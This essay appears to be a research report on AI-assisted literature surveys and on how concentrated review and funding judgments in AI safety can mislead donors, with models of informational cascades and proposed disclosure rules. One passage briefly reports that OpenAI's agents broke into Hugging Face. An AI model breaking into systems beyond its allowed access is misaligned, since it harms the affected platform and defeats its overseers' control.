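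A language model first judges the relevance of about 500 papers, and a simple statistical model learns from those judgments to rank thousands more. The language model then judges the ranked papers in batches of 100, starting from the top, and stops when two batches in a row contain fewer than 4% relevant papers. This stopping rule is an explicit version of Petticrew's idea that reviewers can stop searching once there is little left to gain.

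The system also adds background papers, chosen mainly by how often the relevant papers cite them. It adds at most 16 times the square root of the number of relevant papers, so a topic with 400 relevant papers gets up to 320 background papers.

Zhang and colleagues compared SurveyWeave with seven other systems on 36 topics, mostly in computer science. AI judges scored each survey from 0 to 100 on its evidence, coverage, synthesis, new insight and presentation. These are the results for SurveyWeave, the runner-up and OpenAI's general coding agent:

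| | Overall | Coverage | New insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyWeave | 87.5 | 92.5 | 78.0 |
| SurveyForge | 81.3 | 87.9 | 84.5 |
| Codex | 79.9 | 89.5 | 76.4 |

The mutual checking seems to help. In a separate comparison, SurveyWeave scored 88.5 with it and 84.0 when the agents worked in sequence and checked only their own work.

I would put less weight on the lead over other systems. One of the judges was GPT-6.1 Sol, which also wrote the surveys, although most rival systems used it too. On another test with a different judge, SurveyWeave scored 4.58 out of 5. Codex scored 4.51, and so did a basic system that read only the titles and abstracts of 300 papers from SurveyWeave's collection.

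SurveyWeave took 113 minutes on average to produce a survey and cost about $28 each time, so surveying each of Arb's 70 agendas would cost less than $2,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system could later keep a survey up to date by revising only the sections that new papers affect, which is close to what Arb's team had in mind.

### Do these tests measure importance?

InsightRAG's main test measures resemblance to human surveys by counting how many of their references the system finds. If the human author left out an important paper, the system gets no credit for finding it. The experts who accepted 90 of the 100 extra papers partly corrected for this, but they were asked whether the papers were relevant, and a relevant paper can still describe research that leads to nothing useful.

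Zhang and colleagues recognize that comparing a system's output with a single human survey rewards similarity over quality. They instead compare it with several earlier surveys, and give credit for a perspective those surveys lack and for a specific research agenda. This comes closer to testing judgment, and SurveyWeave did relatively badly on it, coming third. But an AI judge decides whether the survey offers a new agenda, and nobody tests whether the agenda is any good.

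AI judges can also overlook serious faults. Lin and colleagues had three models score surveys for coverage, relevance and structure. A plain language model scored about as well as InsightRAG, although only 55% of its references could be matched to real papers, against more than 99% for InsightRAG. The judges hadn't been asked to check references, so readers couldn't have learned of the problem from the scores alone. InsightRAG's check for real papers would probably have caught AE Studio's invented critique, so Arb has good reason to use something similar.

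Importance does affect which papers SurveyWeave includes. When a section has too many, the system ranks older papers by citations and recent ones by a quality score from a language model. Citations favor areas where it is easy to publish, as Wentworth would point out. The quality score is an expert judgment given without explanation, with a model as the expert. TasteVal's results on choosing experiments provide little evidence that models can tell which new alignment papers will matter in ten years.

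A better test would give a system only the papers published before, say, 2018, and check whether it featured the ones that later proved valuable. Today's models were trained on text about what happened next, so the test would need a model trained only on older text. Somebody would also have to judge which papers had proved valuable, and Flint thought that was extremely hard even years later.

SurveyWeave also needs a person to tell it which topics to survey. For alignment, someone has to draw up a list of agendas first, which is the part Arb's team couldn't automate. At the length Zhang and colleagues asked for, 70 surveys would total more than a million words, so a donor would still need advice about which ones to read.

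## When unaccountable selection becomes a liability

A student who picks a dull paper from someone's reading list loses an afternoon. A foundation that relies on the same list to choose what to fund may waste millions of dollars, and researchers who aren't on it may have to leave the field. How much harm an uncheckable selection does depends mostly on four conditions:

- how much money, or how many careers, follow it
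- whether readers can check it
- whether they can compare it with a rival review
- whether the reviewer ever learns of mistakes

The reviewer's skill matters too, but a group of donors can end up worse off by following a reviewer who is more skilled than any of them.

### One reviewer and 101 donors

Suppose 101 donors face a yes-or-no question, such as whether debate will still work on systems far more capable than people. A reviewer gets questions like this right 80% of the time, while each donor, thinking alone, is right 60% of the time. Any one donor does better by following the reviewer.

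If all the donors follow, the group is right 80% of the time. If they all decide for themselves and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average 60.6 of them get the answer right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

The advantage shrinks quickly when some donors follow the reviewer and the others still think for themselves:

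| Donors who follow | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 101 | 80% |

If five donors follow the reviewer, they do no harm, because the reviewer knows more than any donor and deserves some extra weight. But if thirty do, they nearly decide the result. When the reviewer is wrong, 51 of the other 71 donors have to be right to outvote them, which happens less than 3% of the time.

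Donors can also lose their independence without following a reviewer. Suppose they all read the same forum, and it misleads them on a quarter of questions. Each donor is right 36% of the time on those questions and 68% of the time on the rest, so each still averages 60%. But the majority is now right only about 75% of the time, so the donors would do better to follow the reviewer.

Following also puts more money on the right answer, on average 80% compared with 60% when donors decide independently. If every dollar does the same amount of good, following is the better policy. But when donors follow, the right answer gets nothing one time in five, and the mistake may never be discovered.

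Donors could avoid most of this by writing down their own answers before they read the review, then pooling them. The pooled answer would be right 98% of the time, and they could all donate based on it.

### How donors come to copy one another

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explain how sensible people can throw away what they know. In an informational cascade, it is rational for each person to copy the people ahead and ignore their own information. Their simplest model works like this:

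1. People decide one at a time whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. People can see what earlier people did, but not their hints.
2. The first person follows their own hint. The second does the same as the first if their hint agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them whatever their own hint, because the two earlier decisions outweigh it.
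4. The third person's choice therefore tells the fourth nothing new. The fourth copies too, and so does everyone after that.

If each person's hint is right 60% of the time, as in the donor example, there is about a 94% chance that a cascade has begun by the time four people have decided. The cascade settles on the right answer only 63% of the time. If the same 101 donors had voted without watching each other, the result would have been right 98% of the time.

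Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the person with the best information decides first, everyone else follows, so a well-informed reviewer who speaks first starts a cascade at once. In the example, a donor who privately disagrees with the reviewer should still think the reviewer has a 73% chance of being right. Four donors who all disagreed would together have enough evidence to overrule the reviewer, but they would have to tell each other that they disagreed, because their donations show only that they followed.

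The group would do better if the least-informed people decided first, though according to the paper it is hard to see how that would happen spontaneously. A fund could arrange it by collecting ratings from junior staff before senior staff speak.

The paper opens with a manuscript that one journal has rejected. A referee at the next journal who knows this will lean toward rejecting it too, and after two rejections a third is even more likely. Grant applications can fail in the same way. Larks thought that when a large funder has rejected an organization, a small donor who likes it is probably wrong. That may be true of each donor, but if they all defer to the large funder, nobody is left to correct its mistakes.

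Cascades break easily, so a few independent findings, published where everyone can see them, can do a lot of good. In one calculation, where each person's hint was right 75% of the time, the probability that the correct cascade was in progress at the 1,000th person was 0.81. Adding an average of one public piece of evidence per 1,000 people, each only as reliable as one person's hint, raised the probability to 0.86, and adding ten raised it to 0.98.

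Unlike the people in this model, real donors can also read each other's reasons. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later work, that learning from others can combine information efficiently or block learning completely. Reviewers who publish their reasons make the efficient outcome more likely.

### When readers take an omission as a verdict

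Arb Research warns readers not to hold an omission against anyone, and Shah gave a similar warning about his newsletter. Readers have some reason to ignore these warnings, because an omission is evidence if the reviewer has looked at the work. But readers usually can't tell how strong that evidence is.

Suppose half of all agendas are good, and a reviewer lists 90% of the good ones they examine and 30% of the weak ones. If the reviewer examined every agenda, one missing from the list has a 12.5% chance of being good. If they examined a random half, the chance is 39%. A donor who sees only the list can't tell these cases apart, and may reject an agenda the reviewer never examined. The reviewer could solve this problem by also listing the agendas they examined and turned down.

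### How concentrated is the money?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, already has a great deal of influence. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists roughly $550 million in donations for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, or nearly three quarters. Its share is forecast to fall to a little over half in 2026, or $1 billion out of about $1.8 billion, because other large donors are growing faster.

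These figures are best guesses and include some double counting. The 2026 figure for Coefficient also looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it through global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for all its other causes, including AI safety.

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events and grants in the field, concludes by contrast that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, led by about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and related programs. But the dataset is probably missing a lot of private money, because it records only about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, less than the bulletin attributes to Coefficient for 2025 alone. It does show that researchers now have more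 places to apply than they did in 2020.

Judgment about what to fund may be getting more concentrated even where the sources of money are not. Coefficient Giving reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it more than doubled the amount it directed for donors other than its main backer, Good Ventures. Like the followers in the example, these donors each have a good reason to use an experienced adviser, but they add no independent opinion about what to fund.

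Lewars (2026), who advises major donors, describes how this affects organizations that need grants in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If an organization drops a project at this point, the funder never sees it and can't learn that it discouraged a good idea. Smaller funders also tend to follow the large ones' assessments. Lewars discloses that he runs an advisory firm and a fund that could gain if donors spread their money around.

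He proposes a useful test of funding concentration, asking whether another funder could step in if the main one left. He thinks many organizations have no such backup. A reviewer who influences such an organization's main funder can put it out of business with one mistaken paragraph.

The stakes are likely to rise soon. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees will also have money to donate, though most of their shares are locked up until spring. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but newly rich donors with little time need someone else to select what to fund.

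### Reviewer, reviewed and funder in one community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper studies four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

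Their introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads its recommended books and forums, and decides on a career in AI safety. The student then builds language models at work and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. The reading list, the career advice and the research have all come from the same community.

The study describes how the community works and doesn't show that its beliefs are false, but it does suggest why a reviewer's mistake could go uncorrected. Readers who might have caught it often learned the subject from the same sources, just as the donors all read one forum. Mistakes about careers are also harder to undo than mistakes about money, because a donor can switch agendas next year but someone who has spent five years on a doctorate can't recover that time.

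Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one boundary of this community. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into AI safety, AI ethics (which deals more with present harms such as bias) or a mixture. They then examined co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within the same group.

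That number overstates the separation, because about half of these authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also emphasize that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and would appear between almost any two groups.

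The study counted co-authorship rather than citations, and people can read and cite researchers they never work with. Still, a reviewer in AI safety who asks colleagues what to include will probably hear about little work from AI ethics.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff point to the AI safety community's close relationship with major donors and repeat a criticism that the field is a "near-monoculture". They also note that the community gets little feedback about what works, which makes outside critics more valuable.

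Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field gave up some of academia's strengths when it built its own institutions. A reader who thought the charge of insularity was exaggerated replied that most participants in MATS, a research training program, publish at mainstream conferences. This is a fair point about papers, but conference referees check a paper's methods and usually have no say in which agendas get funded.

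Funding ties can also link a reviewer to the people under review. Arb Research's 2025 catalogue covers many projects its own funder supports. TNW describes a similar overlap in the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, one of which, Redwood Research, has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient.

That grant came mostly from a Facebook fortune, so it gave Redwood no obvious reason to judge OpenAI leniently. Future grants may be funded by shares in AI companies. A reviewer whose salary depends on Anthropic's share price would have a conflict of interest when comparing Anthropic's safety research with OpenAI's, and readers would need to know about it.

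### The case for leaving reviewers alone

Anyone who dislikes a review can publish another one. The 101-donor example suggests this is a powerful remedy. If an equally skilled reviewer publicly disagrees with the first, the two opinions cancel out and every donor goes back to their own judgment. But the second reviewer has to reach an opinion independently and then find readers.

Having more independent decision-makers can be dangerous when a project could do serious damage, because one enthusiastic funder is enough for it to go ahead. Lewars takes this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, seriously, but he expects fewer than fifteen large funders and thinks so few would be fairly safe. They wouldn't be safe if each decided alone. If fifteen funders each wrongly approved a harmful project 20% of the time, there would be a 96% chance that at least one would fund it. His better answer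 is that funders should share their assessments before they act.

Comments can fix some errors quickly, as they did when a reader spotted invented paper titles in Arb's catalogue. But comments work best on facts that somebody already knows, so they can't correct a wrong forecast about which agenda will matter in ten years.

An openly partial review can also be safer for readers than one that sounds neutral. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommends organizations he believes are doing good work, and says he has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, three times. Readers know whose opinion it is and that it may already have influenced a large fund. An anonymous ranking based on the same preferences would give them less reason to be careful.

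The best argument against strict requirements is that they might prevent reviews from being written at all. Larks could not disclose all his conflicts of interest in 2021, so a rule requiring full disclosure would have blocked that year's review. He and Shah both stopped partly because the work had worn them down, and more paperwork would not have helped them continue. So reviewers should disclose only as much as the likely use of their review requires.

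### Disclosures matched to the stakes

A short set of disclosures would cover most of the danger. Each row adds to the ones above it:

| Selection | What may follow from it | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading list | A few hours of reading | Who chose it and when, which topics they know little about, and where to comment |
| Field map | Career choices and donors' shortlists | Where the reviewer searched, what they considered and rejected, who paid, and a dated list of corrections |
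| Funding recommendation | An organization's survival | Ties to each organization, any reliance on private information, dated predictions, and an independent second opinion |

A reading list needs very little accountability because readers can judge the papers for themselves. If the author signs the list and says where it is weak, readers can tell when to look elsewhere, and they can use a comment box to report mistakes.

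The list of rejected work matters most in a field map, because people use the map to decide what to ignore. Someone making a rival map can also start from the list instead of repeating the search. A short reason for each rejection is enough. Dated corrections show readers what has changed since they last looked.

A reviewer making a funding recommendation should name their ties to each organization. If a reviewer can't reveal a tie, somebody else should write that entry. The predictions should cover rejected applicants as well as successful ones. The second opinion should come from someone in a different school of thought, who writes it before reading the first.

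The requirements for a selection should depend on how people use it, whatever its author calls it. A reading list that a popular course assigns to thousands of students can steer as many careers as a field map, and should meet the same requirements. Lewars's test works well for reviews that affect funding. If an organization couldn't replace the money it would lose after a bad review, the reviewer should meet all the requirements.

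An independent opinion on a whole research agenda would cost little compared with the money at stake. Even at ten times what the Alignment Journal's conference trial paid per paper, it would add less than 1% to a $1 million grant.
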